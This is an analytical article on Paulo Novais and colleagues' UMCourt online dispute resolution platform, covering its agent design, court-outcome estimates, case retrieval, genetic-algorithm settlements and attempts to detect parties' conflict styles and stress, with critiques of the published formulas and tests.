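# Paulo Novais on online dispute resolution and the UMCourt project

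## Online dispute resolution and the UMCourt project

Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling disputes by negotiation, mediation or arbitration, wholly or partly over a network. It developed alongside electronic commerce, where buyer and seller may live in different countries and a lawsuit can easily cost more than the goods. Paulo Novais, a computer scientist at the University of Minho in Braga, Portugal, developed the ODR research platform UMCourt with colleagues from computing and law. They built it as part of TIARAC ("Telematics and Artificial Intelligence in Alternative Conflict Resolution"), a publicly funded Portuguese project that began in 2006. The software estimates what a court would award, shows this estimate to the parties and proposes settlements.

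### From the meeting room to the network

In a negotiation, the parties deal only with each other. A mediator, whom both sides choose, guides the talks but cannot impose a result. An arbitrator hears both sides and then makes a decision, which is usually binding.

Negotiation can also find solutions that a simple split would miss. In *Using Case-Based Reasoning and Principled Negotiation to provide decision support*, Carneiro, Novais and colleagues (2012) retell an old story about two children who quarrel over the last orange. Their mother cuts it in half, then learns that the brother wanted the juice and the sister wanted the rind for a cake. Dividing the orange is distributive bargaining. The UMCourt team preferred integrative bargaining, which here would mean asking what each child wants the orange for.

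When these procedures move online, the parties don't have to travel or meet at the same time, and those who answer by message have time to think. But Carneiro and Novais, in *Making Justice More Accessible* (2014), point out that text carries no tone of voice, posture or facial expression. A mediator in the same room would notice that someone is exhausted and call a break, but e-mails give few signs of exhaustion. People with poor internet access or little computer experience are also at a disadvantage.

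The ODR scholars Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin described technology as a "fourth party" to the dispute, alongside the two disputants and the neutral third party. The term covers tools ranging from a chat window that carries messages to a program that drafts the settlement. In 2002, Peruginelli and Chiti divided these tools into two generations. First-generation systems connect people by e-mail, chat, forum or video, and the people do all the planning and deciding, as when a mediator meets a divorcing couple in a video room. Andrade, Barbieri and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in ODR* (2010), describe a second-generation system as one that proposes solutions, needs less human intervention and works through software agents. Such a system might take in the couple's priorities and suggest who should keep the house.

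Novais and his co-authors placed UMCourt close to the second generation, but it is less clear how much automation they wanted. In the conclusion of *Online Dispute Resolution* (2014), Carneiro, Novais and colleagues write that research should aim at fully automated systems, then immediately call this aim "rather utopic". They also doubt that full autonomy is desirable. They defend the goal on the grounds that pursuing it will produce useful tools for people who know little law.

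### What happens if the talks fail

To judge an offer, a party needs some idea of the alternative. The best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA) usually means the best thing a party can do without a deal. In the UMCourt papers, it means only the best result the party could get in court. The WATNA is the worst such result, and the MLATNA is the most likely one.

*Artificial Intelligence and Online Dispute Resolution*, by Lodder and Zeleznikow, includes a divorce example that illustrates these terms, using Split-Up, a program that predicts how an Australian court would divide a couple's property. The husband receives 58 percent if the court accepts his claims, which is his BATNA in UMCourt's sense, and 35 percent if it accepts his wife's, which is his WATNA. If the court accepts his account but gives her custody of the children, he receives 40 percent, which is his MLATNA when she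 will probably get custody. Lodder and Zeleznikow advise a husband in that position to take the 40 percent, since a trial would add legal fees and prolong the conflict.

The zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA, is the range of settlements that both parties would accept. If the husband would take no less than 40 percent and the wife would concede no more than 45, any share for him between those figures lies in the zone. Andrade and colleagues also use the term for the overlap between the parties' possible court results, with BATNA and WATNA as its limits. This is a different range, because someone who dreads a trial may accept less than any court would order. They acknowledge that their zone may not exactly match the traditional one.

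Andrade and colleagues insisted on the worst case because people in disputes tend to overrate their chances, and a best-case figure alone may encourage them to turn down generous offers. The researchers considered a clear view of the risk more important than the most likely outcome, which is hard to estimate.

A software agent is a program with its own task that acts with some autonomy and exchanges messages with other programs. In UMCourt, one agent looks up the statutes that bear on a claim and passes them to another agent, which works out the worst result in court. Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by finding similar past cases and adapting their solutions. In an example from the *Online Dispute Resolution* survey by Carneiro and colleagues, someone who got wet under a cloudy sky last week takes an umbrella when the sky looks the same today. They also use the example to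 show how hard it is for a system's designer to decide which features make two cases similar. Clouds are clearly relevant to whether it will rain, unlike the day of the week, but the relevant features of a legal dispute are much less obvious.

### Novais and his collaborators

Novais earned his doctorate at Minho in 2003. A biography from IGI Global, an academic publisher, lists him around 2016 as an associate professor there, head of the Intelligent Systems Lab and president of the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence. He started in knowledge representation and multi-agent systems, then moved towards ambient intelligence, the study of surroundings that sense and respond to the people in them. UMCourt drew on both interests, first for its legal reasoning and later to try to measure the parties' stress.

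Davide Carneiro, who held a doctoral grant for part of the period, is first author on most of the main papers. José Neves worked in the same informatics department. Francisco Andrade, of Minho's law school, provided legal expertise, and Diovana Barbieri, of the law faculty at Salamanca, worked with him on consumer law.

John Zeleznikow, of Victoria University in Melbourne, had already spent years building negotiation software. For Split-Up, he and his colleagues had identified 94 variables relevant to dividing property and trained a neural network on decided cases. With Emilia Bellucci he had built Family_Winner, in which each spouse rates the disputed items with numbers that sum to 100. The program gives an item to whoever values it more, then adjusts the remaining ratings before the next round. Solicitors and mediators who evaluated Family_Winner liked the trade-offs it suggested but objected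 that it ignored justice, because Australian family law puts the children's needs ahead of what either parent wants. UMCourt instead estimates the court's decision first and then considers the parties' preferences.

The main papers run from about 2009, when the team presented its agent architecture in *The legal precedent in online dispute resolution*, to 2014.

### A survey of what already existed

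The team bases its argument for a new platform largely on its survey of 24 commercial providers and six research projects. A 2004 count had found 115 ODR sites, and Carneiro and colleagues did not try to cover them all. They picked the providers they considered most important, added some newer sites and aimed for a spread of fields. For each provider, they recorded whether it offered information, services or training, which procedures it handled, what the system relied on and what tools its users had. They did not credit a site with video-conferencing if it only arranged a call through someone else's software.

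Eighteen of the 24 entries in their table list human experts as a core resource, and only one, SmartSettle, lists optimization algorithms. The parties usually supplied information through plain web forms, or outside the system by e-mail or fax. The paper concludes that people were still doing even the simple tasks and that most systems were still first-generation.

The oldest of the research projects, a rule-based program from 1980, modelled how lawyers and insurance adjusters settle product liability claims. EXPERTIUS advised Mexican judges on maintenance payments, and ALIS dealt with European intellectual property law. PERSUADER mediated in labour disputes by combining past cases with a numerical model of what each side wanted. SmartSettle and Family_Winner searched for trade-offs between the parties' stated preferences.

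The survey is believable as a description of the better-known services of the time. It does not show how automated the industry was as a whole, because it has no criterion for "most important" and no measure of automation beyond its own descriptions. One listed site had apparently been inactive since 2000. The survey lists SmartSettle as both a provider and a research project, and Family_Winner was a co-author's own system.

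### How the platform worked

UMCourt ran on JADE, a Java framework that keeps a register of software agents and handles the messages between them. Costa, Carneiro and colleagues, in *An Agent-Based Approach to Consumer's Law Dispute Resolution* (2010), describe four high-level agents:

- Security opened user sessions, controlled access and started or stopped the other agents.
- Knowledge Base read and stored the case files.
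- Reasoning computed the BATNA, the WATNA and the likely outcomes.
- Interface presented the results and gave users access to the relevant laws.

The team had broken these down into 20 simpler agents by then. The design was attractive because adding a new branch of law required only a few extra agents on top of the existing core.

One prototype, for labour law, turned provisions of the Portuguese labour code into rules that calculated the best and worst court results, for example when a worker leaves a job with just cause. The other, for consumer law, dealt with defective goods. It checked the legal conditions and deadlines, then returned one of five answers: repair, replacement, a lower price, cancellation of the contract, or no claim.

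Costa and colleagues illustrate it with an invented buyer who receives a product on 22 October 2009, finds four days later that it does not match the seller's description, and hands it in on 30 October. The program calculates that 11 days have passed since delivery, which is within the warranty period, and seven since the buyer found the defect, which is within the two-month limit. It concludes that the producer must either repair the product free of charge within 30 days or replace it. The researchers concede that this is one of the simplest cases, but the program still saves a lawyer from calculating the time limits. The team had estimated outcomes from past cases in earlier work and planned to do the same for consumer law as a next step.

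### From claim to settlement

A dispute entered UMCourt when one party registered, filled in an online form and uploaded evidence such as invoices. The agents stored the data in a standard format and calculated the best and worst court results from the law and the facts. The design included another agent to search for similar past cases. One chart showed the party the possible results for both sides and the region where past cases clustered.

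At that point the user could talk to the other side, go to court or ask the platform for a solution. In the consumer version, a human neutral checked any solution before the parties saw it, and could change it. The neutral's approval strengthened the standing of the past cases the proposal was based on, and a correction weakened it, so that the system would learn from its mistakes.

By 2014 UMCourt also supported bargaining over several rounds. As Carneiro and Novais describe it, the platform first proposed the most likely outcome, which the parties could accept or rework together on a shared screen. If that failed, it proposed the next most suitable outcome, and so on until they agreed or gave up.

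This order owes something to the model that Lodder and Zeleznikow had proposed. Their three steps are:

1. The system tells the parties what to expect if negotiation fails.
2. The parties try to resolve their differences through structured dialogue or argument.
3. For whatever remains in dispute, the system applies decision analysis and suggests trade-offs.

If the parties reject the result, they return to the dialogue. When neither dialogue nor trade-offs bring progress, they can send the remaining issues to arbitration or to blind bidding, in which each side submits offers that the other cannot see.

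UMCourt and Lodder and Zeleznikow's three-step model both begin with the court's likely decision, and both repeat their steps. UMCourt let the parties talk, but the 2010 and 2014 accounts of its process describe no separate stage of structured argument between the estimate and the proposals, as the three-step model has. The three-step model would therefore be more helpful to a couple who disagree about what happened rather than about who gets what. Lodder and Zeleznikow consider their sequence the most effective, but they do not support this with a trial comparing it with any other.

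### Whether anyone used it

There is no known record of UMCourt handling a real dispute. Case studies appear in the papers, including three in Carneiro, Costa and colleagues (2010), but the one on consumer law adapted the software to that branch of law and used a fictitious buyer as its example. The 2014 account includes no real disputants either, and its claims about lower costs are predictions of what such tools would do. There may have been a small unpublished trial.

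SmartSettle grew from Ernest Thiessen's doctoral thesis into a commercial service. Carneiro and Novais, however, present UMCourt as the finished product of TIARAC and mention no operator, launch or customers. The research on stress and behaviour continued, and a 2014 book collects much of it, but there is no sign that the platform was ever released outside the university.

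## Estimating what a court would award

UMCourt worked out the best and worst possible court results from statutory rules and used past cases to fill in the range between them. Most of the published detail concerns labour law, specifically disputes between workers and employers over compensation at the end of a contract.

### Why the worst case matters

*Using BATNAs and WATNAs in Online Dispute Resolution*, by Andrade, Novais and colleagues, gives another reason besides overconfidence not to rely on the BATNA alone. The BATNA has no probability attached, so it may be a very unlikely result. Adding the WATNA gives the party a range, and the wider the range, the riskier it usually is to refuse a settlement.

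Suppose two workers each have an offer of 5,500. One could get between 5,000 and 6,000 in court, and the other between nothing and 11,000. By refusing the offer, the first risks losing at most 500, but the second could lose all 5,500. The paper points out, however, that a narrow range doesn't help a party if even the best result is poor, and that a wide range does little harm if the party can accept the worst result.

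The width of the range is still a crude measure of risk, since the same range could carry a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting nothing or an even chance. Andrade and colleagues describe their analysis as at an early stage and accept that it may need to measure the probability of each outcome. They prefer a range to a single figure because the award depends on whether the court finds each alleged fact proved, partly proved or not proved.

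In their design, one agent calculated the BATNA by assuming that the employee was right about everything, and another calculated the WATNA by assuming that the employee could prove nothing. Each result included the amount of compensation and whether the employee lost the job or got it back. But the chart of possible outcomes positioned the cases by compensation, so it had no obvious place for the value of keeping a job.

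### What a stored case contains

The fullest account of the case search is *Using Case-Based Reasoning and Principled Negotiation*, which Carneiro and colleagues published online in 2012 and in print in 2013. Each stored case has three parts:

- The problem covers the parties, the important dates, what each side wanted and which legal norms the parties and witnesses relied on.
- The solution lists the steps that led to the result, such as a trade-off or a formula for compensation.
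- The outcome records what the parties received, with a score for how often the case has led to a successful proposal.

Storing the solution separately from the outcome is useful because the program can apply the formula behind one worker's award to another worker's wage and years of service. The amount of the first award, such as 2,500, is of little use to the second worker on its own.

### Finding similar cases

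The search began by narrowing the set of past cases. One method, template retrieval, selected those that shared legal norms with the new dispute. Portuguese norms have up to three levels: an article contains numbers, and a number may contain items. The program first looked for cases that cited the same article. If it found too many, it searched again at a more detailed level.

The other method used association rules, patterns that a program finds in past data. In the 2014 survey, Carneiro and colleagues give the example of a rule that parties who rely on norms A and B win 60 percent of the time. A lawyer picked out the relevant rules, and the program grouped the cases that fitted each rule. It then took the candidates for a new dispute from the group it matched.

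Next, the program ranked the remaining cases by similarity. The weighted nearest neighbour method compares the parties' objectives, the norms they cite and the dates, gives each comparison a score, and takes a weighted average:

similarity = (W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + … + Wₙsₙ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)

Each s is the score for one component and each W is its weight. For example, with invented weights of 5 for norms, 3 for objectives and 2 for the date, scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 1 give a similarity of 7.5 / 10, or 0.75. A law expert set the real weights from experience, and the team hoped that the software would later adjust them itself. The 2013 article does not list the weights or compare them with any others.

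The program scores the similarity of two lists of norms by counting the norms they share and dividing by the length of one list. The papers differ on which list to use. Andrade and colleagues divide by the longer one, while the 2013 formula, which contains an apparent misprint, seems to divide by the shorter. Suppose a new dispute cites two norms and an old case cites the same two plus eight others. Dividing by the longer list gives 0.2, while dividing by the shorter gives 1, a perfect match despite the eight extra norms.

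The alternative ranking method, cosine similarity, represents each case as a row of ones and zeros that mark which features it has:

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

For such rows, A · B is the number of features the two cases share, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the number of features in case A. The two lists of norms above would score 2 / (√2 × √10), or about 0.45. This method is faster, but it gives every feature the same weight, so a lawyer can't make the norms count for more.

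### Reusing a past award

The program then adapted the retrieved cases to the new dispute. It replaced names and dates, dropped steps that did not apply, added missing ones and recalculated the award. In an example from the 2013 article, a worker with 5 years of service and a daily wage of 20 received 25 days' pay for each year, or 5 × 25 × 20 = 2,500. For a new worker with 15 years of service and a daily wage of 17, the same formula gives 15 × 25 × 17 = 6,375.

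That estimate depends heavily on the 25 days. Article 396 of Portugal's 2009 labour code covers workers who leave with just cause, for instance because the employer has stopped paying them. As Carneiro and colleagues paraphrase it, the worker receives between 15 and 45 days' pay per year of service, depending on how serious the employer's wrongdoing was. If the new worker's claim falls under this article, the range is wide:

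| Days' pay per year | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 × 15 × 17 | 3,825 |
| 25 | 15 × 25 × 17 | 6,375 |
| 45 | 15 × 45 × 17 | 11,475 |

The article also sets a minimum of three months' pay. With 30-day months, that is 1,530 for this worker, so it makes no difference here. It raises the amount for workers with less than six years of service, because 15 days' pay per year then adds up to less than three months' pay. Under this article, the worker in the old case, who had five years of service, would have had a minimum of 1,800 instead of 1,500.

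The figure of 6,375 is therefore a good estimate only if the two employers behaved about equally badly. The similarity formula has no component for the employer's conduct. One employer might fail to pay three months' wages because a customer didn't pay, and another might withhold them out of spite. If both workers cited the same norms and wanted the same thing at about the same time, the program would rate the cases as nearly identical, although the statute requires the judge to treat them differently.

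### Learning from the result

The parties saw the retrieved cases as dots on a chart that plotted each case's similarity against its utility, or how much its solution would bring them. They could click a dot to see why the program had selected that case.

If the parties accepted the proposal, the program raised the score of the case behind it. If they refused and did not go to court, the program lowered the score and could prompt them to explain why the process had failed. If they went to court, the program raised the score if the judge agreed with the proposal and lowered it if not. It also stored the judgment as a new case, which took little work because the parties had already entered everything except the outcome.

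The score combines two kinds of success. A judgment directly tests the estimate, but parties may accept a proposal because they are tired of arguing, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what a judge would have ordered. Neither similarity formula includes the score, and it is unclear how the score would improve later estimates.

### Using precedents in Portugal

In common law countries such as England, lower courts must follow certain decisions of higher courts. Portugal has a civil law system, in which judges apply written statutes and may depart from earlier decisions. Carneiro and colleagues argue that past cases are still useful there because new disputes and their outcomes often resemble old ones. They add that negotiators and mediators also rely on experience. For support, they cite Kevin Ashley, a researcher on case-based legal reasoning, who had considered whether such work made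 sense in civil law countries. They call his answer "conclusive", although he said only that it "may well be" yes.

The argument is reasonable, because earlier decisions can help predict a judge's decision without binding the judge, as long as judges decide similar cases similarly. The UMCourt papers give no figures on how often they do. The 2014 survey warns that with each new statute, someone must find and rewrite the affected rules, and that old cases may mislead once courts start deciding differently.

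The survey nevertheless favours combining the two methods. Using only rules would commit the system to one reading of a law that has several possible readings, and relying only on a search through cases could become slow.

### Problems with the printed rule

Carneiro, Costa and colleagues (2010), in *Providing relevant knowledge in disputes*, and the 2014 survey print the same simplified IF–THEN rule for Article 396. For a permanent contract with no extra damage, it comes down to this:

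WATNA = 3 × (monthly salary + seniority)

BATNA = 45 × (daily salary + seniority)

Both lines omit the years of service. For a worker who earns 17 a day and gets no seniority pay, the WATNA is 1,530 and the BATNA is 765, so the best result is half the worst. The ratio is the same at any wage, because 45 days' pay is half of three months' pay.

The papers do not define "seniority". If it means years of service, 15 years would give a BATNA of 1,440 and a WATNA of 1,575, which still wrongly puts the BATNA below the WATNA. If it means seniority pay, the rule adds the same sum to a daily wage and to a monthly one.

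Multiplying the 45 days by the years of service gives the correct BATNA of 11,475 for the worker with 15 years. The rule would also have to apply the three-month minimum to the BATNA, because otherwise someone with one year of service would still have a best result of 765 and a worst of 1,530. Temporary contracts need a similar correction, because the rule applies their minimum, which is the pay for the remaining months, only to the WATNA.

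The text of the 2013 article correctly explains that the 15 to 45 days apply to each year of service. But it introduces its listing in almost the same words as the 2010 paper, and the variables it defines do not include years of service. The mistake may be only in the papers and not in the software, since the authors call the rule a simplification and their 6,375 example does multiply by the years. They do not report checking the software's BATNA and WATNA against hand calculations, which would settle the question.

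A more serious problem is that the rule's worst case assumes the worker has proved just cause, so its WATNA is the least that such a worker can get. A worker who fails to prove just cause may get no compensation at all. The WATNA agent that Andrade and colleagues describe allowed for this, because it assumed that the employee could prove nothing.

The difference could easily change a decision. If the worker with 15 years of service is offered 3,500, refusing looks safe because the offer is below the rule's corrected WATNA of 3,825. But if the worker has an even chance of losing and getting nothing, and would otherwise receive 6,375, the average result in court is about 3,190 before legal costs, which is less than the offer. A WATNA that leaves out the possibility of losing would encourage the overconfidence that the team introduced it to counter.

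### What "most likely" means

The papers define the most likely outcome, or MLATNA, in several ways. The 2014 survey uses the result of the single most similar past case and states a "high probability" that a court would decide the same way. The 2010 workshop paper also uses the region of the chart where similarity is highest. For a fictitious worker, that region gives a likely award of between 500 and 650. The 2013 article marks a region on a regression line drawn through the cases. For consumer disputes, the MLATNA came directly from the legal rules.

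Andrade and colleagues instead judged likelihood by how many past cases lay close together, and gave some cases more weight depending on which court decided them and whether the precedent was binding. According to the 2013 article, no precedents are binding in Portugal. If so, that second factor would make no difference there.

The definitions can lead to very different estimates. Suppose ten fairly similar cases ended in awards of about 2,000 and one very similar case ended in an award of 6,000. The survey's definition gives 6,000, while counting nearby cases gives about 2,000.

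A similarity score of 0.9 means that two cases share many recorded features, not that they have a 90 percent chance of ending the same way. To read the score as a probability, someone would have to check how often pairs of cases with that score ended alike. The workshop paper treats each case's similarity as its "likeliness to occur" without making this check.

The workshop paper treats the distance between the BATNA and the WATNA as the zone of possible agreement, instead of the overlap between the two parties' court results. In a dispute over a single sum, the two are the same, because the worker's best result is the employer's worst. Andrade and colleagues wanted the software to check whether this zone existed before looking for a settlement, since no agreement would be possible without one. If both parties' ranges come from the same rules, the check will always find a zone, even when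 the parties would never agree.

### How the team tested the method

The 2013 paper reports tests on 127 decided labour cases that legal experts supplied. The team limited the tests to 36 norms of the labour code. The cases concerned five articles, on job functions, missing professional qualifications, the general duties of both sides, and the rights and obligations of employees. The tests did not cover the compensation rule in Article 396.

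Most of the tests measured speed. The researchers ran the association-rule search 100 times on randomly chosen cases and found it fast. Template retrieval was much slower when the database was remote, and nearest neighbour was slightly slower than cosine similarity. They expected running times to grow in proportion to the number of cases. They note that speed is not critical in a dispute that lasts hours or days.

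The article's section on efficacy gives an example in which pre-selection failed 66 percent of the time. A failure here means only that the search did not meet one of its own settings, usually because it returned too many cases, and had to run again, not that the program predicted the wrong award.

The team also asked students and teachers from master's courses in law and informatics to set up disputes and try to resolve them. The platform proposed many more solutions for disputes about employees' rights and obligations, the subject of most of its stored cases. Disputes on other topics were less likely to end in agreement. The informatics participants knew little about labour law, and their talks often failed because they were unrealistic about their chances. The team then began showing participants past cases and the best, worst and most likely results before the talks. After this change,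 participants reached agreement more often and faster, and their settlements were closer to the past cases.

This is the most direct evidence that the estimates helped, and it fits the argument about overconfidence. But its weight is hard to judge, because the article doesn't report the number of participants or the success rates, and it describes no control group. Some people may have improved with practice. Participants settled close to past cases, but this doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, since the platform had just shown them those cases.

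The article does not compare any prediction with a real judgment, although the team had the data to do so. They could have hidden the result of one of the 127 cases, predicted it from the other 126, and repeated this for every case. That would have shown how far off the estimates typically were, and whether the expert's weights gave better estimates than equal weights.

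## Proposing settlements and reading the parties' behaviour

Once UMCourt had estimated what a court might award, it could propose settlements. The team published two methods for generating them. One drew on past cases, and the other used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions through repeated variation and selection. The team also wanted the platform to detect how the parties were behaving and adjust its proposals in response.

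### The bargaining loop

A program called the Blackboard agent ran the talks. It posted each proposal to a shared space, collected the answers and chose the next proposal. In their 2013 article on case-based reasoning, Carneiro and colleagues describe how a round works. The first proposal is the most likely court outcome. Each party can accept it, refuse it, edit it, suggest something new, ignore it or leave the talks. The next proposal depends on the answers:

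- If only one party sent a new or edited proposal, the agent posts it.
- If several parties did, the agent builds a new proposal from what theirs have in common.
- If their proposals are too different, the agent moves to the next most similar past case on its list.

The talks end when everyone accepts, someone leaves or the list of proposals runs out. The process favours parties who write their own proposals. If the platform suggests 6,400, the worker changes this to 7,000 and the employer refuses without making a counter-proposal, the next proposal is 7,000.

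In the team's tests with students and teachers, talks succeeded more often when the participants created solutions than when some of them only answered yes or no. The team therefore added a second mode for people who can't or won't make proposals. In this mode, the platform takes the parties through the steps of a similar past negotiation, and they can only agree, disagree or ignore each step. If everyone agrees, the talks end. If a majority agrees, the agent posts the next step, and if a majority disagrees, it starts again with a different past negotiation.

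These rules don't work well for two parties, the usual number in a labour dispute. A majority of two parties means both, and if both agree, the talks are already over, so the platform can never reach the second step. The written description also has no rule for when one party says yes and the other says no.

The 2013 article calls the open mode "mediation" and the yes-or-no mode "guided negotiation". But *Using mediation to solve disputes with avoiding parties* (Carneiro, Novais and colleagues, 2010) uses "mediation" for a tool aimed at people who do not make proposals.

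### Generating settlements with a genetic algorithm

The case search depended on the quality of its stored cases. In *Using genetic algorithms to create solutions for conflict resolution*, Carneiro, Novais and Neves (2012) replaced the search with a method that needs no past cases.

The program represents a settlement as a table with a row for each disputed item and a column for each party. Each cell holds that party's share of the item, so every row adds up to 1. For an item that the parties can't divide, such as a car, one cell is 1 and the others are 0. The program also needs the market value of each item, and each party distributes 100 points among the items, as in Family_Winner.

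The program first fills a set of tables at random. It scores each table from every party's point of view, selects the best ones for each party and produces a new generation from them in three ways:

- Mutation moves a small share of an item from one party to another, or sometimes gives an indivisible item to a new owner.
- Crossover swaps the rows for one item between two tables.
- Heredity copies a table unchanged.

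The process stops after a fixed number of generations. The score, which the paper calls fitness, serves as the settlement's utility for one party:

utility = Wₘ × (market value received / total market value) + Wₚ × (1 − average gap)

The gap for an item is the difference between the share the party receives and the fraction of its points it gave the item. Wₘ and Wₚ are the weights of market value and personal value, and they are equal in the tests.

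Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a car worth 10,000 and savings of 30,000. Ana gives the car 70 points and the savings 30, while Ben gives the car 20 and the savings 80. If Ana gets the car and 30 percent of the savings, she receives 19,000 of the 40,000, or 0.475. Her gaps are 0.3 for the car and 0 for the savings, which average 0.15, so the personal part is 1 − 0.15, or 0.85. Her utility is the average of 0.475 and 0.85, about 0.66.

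| Division | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the car and 30% of the savings | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.675 |
| Ben gets the car and 30% of the savings | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The formula correctly scores the first division higher, since each party gets more of what they want. But the personal part measures how closely the shares match the points, not how much the party gains. If Ana also received the rest of the savings, the personal part of her score would fall from 0.85 to 0.5. With four items, as in the team's tests, a party who receives everything gets 0.25 for the personal part, and a party who receives nothing gets 0.75. The market part offsets this, but the party with everything still scores only 0.625 overall, against 0.375 for the party with nothing.

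The authors chose this formula because it produces balanced settlements that the parties are more likely to accept. They describe their alternative as greedier. It adds the gap instead of subtracting it, so it would reward Ana for losing the car she wants.

Another problem with the mean utility is that market values have no effect on how it ranks settlements, and the program proposes the settlement with the highest mean first. Because the program always distributes everything, the parties' shares of the total market value add up to 1, and their average is the same for every settlement. The authors gave market values the same weight as personal values because this seemed to lead to fairer settlements.

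### What the tests found

The researchers set up negotiations between four students over four items. Three were indivisible, worth 20,000, 50,000 and 60,000, and the fourth was 30,000 in money. The program ran for up to 100 generations with 100 tables in each. The last column below gives the result of the printed formula, with equal weights, for the best settlement that the paper gives in each scenario.

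| Scenario | Crossover / heredity / mutation (%) | Generation of best settlement | Reported mean utility | Mean from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 0 / 80 | 5 | 0.7056 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 80 / 0 / 20 | 18 | 0.5312 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 20 / 0 / 80 | 35 | 0.5250 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 65 | 0.5313 | 0.531 |

Scenarios 1, 2 and 4 used the same items and preferences. The authors conclude that the best settlements come from frequent mutation without heredity, largely because of the high score in scenario 1. But that score does not follow from their formula, under which the three settlements are equally good.

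The program found the best settlement sooner in scenario 1, but the paper reports only one run of each scenario. Because the method relies on chance, another run might have given a different order.

The mean also does not show the large differences between the parties. In scenario 1, the third student received 67,500 of the 160,000 and the fourth only 9,300. In scenario 3, two students put all their points on the same indivisible item. One got it, and the other received just 4,500 in money, to which they had given no points. The authors recognise that no satisfactory settlement exists in such a case, yet the mean is only 0.006 lower than in the other scenarios.

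Carneiro and colleagues report that the genetic algorithm usually took less than a second, while the case search took several seconds. They also argue that the algorithm can cover nearly all possible settlements. Their test was too small to show the benefit, since there are only 64 ways to give three indivisible items to four people, and a simple program could check them all.

### The most likely outcome and the best one

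In their 2014 description of the platform, Carneiro and Novais write that UMCourt presents its first proposal to the parties as the one that maximises their gain, given its economic value and their preferences. But the most likely court outcome can easily differ from the one that maximises their gain, because court outcomes depend on the law and the evidence, while the parties' gain depends on what they want.

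If Ben can prove that he owns the car, a court may well let him keep it and give Ana most of the savings. That is the second division in the table, with a mean of 0.45, but another division would give both of them a higher utility. Similarly, the mother in the story of the orange gave each child half, although both could have done better.

In a dispute over a single sum, no outcome can maximise both parties' gains, because every extra euro for the worker costs the employer a euro. A settlement may save both of them legal fees, but many different amounts would do that.

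The message could do harm because the platform was meant for people who know little law and would have trouble checking it. Ana and Ben might accept the court's likely division without looking for a better trade. The platform could avoid this by showing two proposals, one labelled as what a court would probably order and the other as the best trade it had found.

### The 2014 book and its reviewers

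A mediator in the same room as the parties can see how they react to a proposal. The loss of these cues online is the main theme of *Conflict Resolution and its Context* (Carneiro, Novais and Neves, 2014). The book argues that existing platforms ignore the parties' stress and conflict styles, and that software could recover some of this information by observing the parties.

The book has 13 chapters in four parts. The first part covers the problems with courts and their alternatives, and the second presents UMCourt. The third describes experiments with surroundings that sense the parties' behaviour, and has chapters on conflict style and stress. The fourth gives the results and conclusions.

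Ashley and Savelka (2014) reviewed Carneiro, Novais and Neves's book *Conflict Resolution and its Context* for the *International Journal of Online Dispute Resolution*. The team had cited Kevin Ashley in support of using past cases in Portugal. The reviewers call the book an excellent introduction to alternative dispute resolution and a valuable primer for developers. They find the method for classifying conflict styles plausible and the stress experiments among the most interesting parts.

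Their main criticism is that the authors offer "no solid empirical support" for the claim that more information about the parties' state leads to more settlements. They also wanted to see a settlement that the genetic algorithm produced for a labour dispute. They doubt that every reader will find the authors' long-term goal of a largely autonomous system feasible or desirable. In one of the book's imagined scenes, an assistant watches how a user blinks and moves the mouse, then plays music he likes and changes the colour of the walls to keep him in a positive mood.

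Ashley and Savelka also thought the team had missed a more urgent use for AI. Large commercial services handle great numbers of small disputes between buyers and sellers, and their records could help predict outcomes and detect fraudulent claims. Many of these buyers would never sue a seller abroad, so a BATNA based on a court case means little to them. A seller's wish to protect its reputation may do more to produce a settlement.

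### Inferring conflict style from proposals

The team used five conflict styles defined by Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann in 1974. Competing people pursue their own interests at the other side's expense, while accommodating people give up their own interests to satisfy the other side. Avoiding people do not deal with the conflict. Collaborating people look for a solution that fully satisfies both sides, and compromising people settle for one that gives each side part of what it wants.

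A questionnaire could ask people about their style, but Carneiro, Gomes and colleagues, in *Automatic Classification of Personal Conflict Styles in Conflict Resolution*, point out that they could lie and that their behaviour may change under stress. The program instead classifies what they do in each round. It compares the utility of a party's proposal with the range of possible outcomes, which it divides at the midpoint and at the quarter points. For the worker whose award could lie between 3,825 and 11,475, the rules give these labels:

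| Worker's response | Style |
|---|---|
| Asks for more than 11,475 | Competing |
| Asks for about 9,563 to 11,475 | Collaborating |
| Asks for about 5,738 to 9,562 | Compromising |
| Asks for 3,825 to about 5,737 | Collaborating |
| Asks for less than 3,825 | Accommodating |
| Ignores the proposal | Avoiding |

The program can add a secondary tendency to the main label. It combines all rounds so far, giving exponentially less weight to older ones, so that it can detect a change of style.

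Some of the labels are hard to defend. A worker who demands 11,400, almost the best possible award, is labelled collaborating, although the demand leaves very little for the employer. The authors say that such a party may be trying to exploit the other side's weaknesses. In their 2014 paper, Carneiro and Novais describe proposals near the party's own BATNA as competitive, which contradicts the table but is more sensible. A single sum also doesn't show whether someone is trying to understand the other side's needs, which is central to collaborating.

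The labels also depend on the estimates of the BATNA and WATNA. If the BATNA is estimated too low, a worker with a strong claim will look greedy. Someone who doesn't reply may be avoiding the conflict, or may be at work or waiting for a lawyer's advice.

The authors say that parties in their experiments often began by avoiding the conflict and became more cooperative as they gained confidence, while others began with high demands and later compromised. *Developing Dynamic Conflict Resolution Models*, by Carneiro, Gomes and colleagues, describes the same classifier and pattern. Neither paper gives the number of participants or compares the labels with a questionnaire or a mediator's judgement. Such a comparison would have been a useful check, even if questionnaires are imperfect.

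### Inferring stress and fatigue

In the main stress study, *Multimodal behavioral analysis for non-invasive stress detection*, Carneiro, Castillo and colleagues (2012) observed 19 people using technological devices. They induced different levels of stress in different phases and examined its effects on eight behavioural, physical and cognitive features.

The version for dispute resolution used touchscreens, motion sensors in the devices and video cameras. The genetic algorithm paper associates stress with less accurate and more forceful touches and with more sudden movements. The 2014 paper, however, reports that stressed people moved the mouse in straighter lines, typed faster and held each key for less time. Tired people became less efficient. Carneiro and Novais call the difference between tired and rested users statistically significant, but they do not give its size or the number of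 people in these studies.

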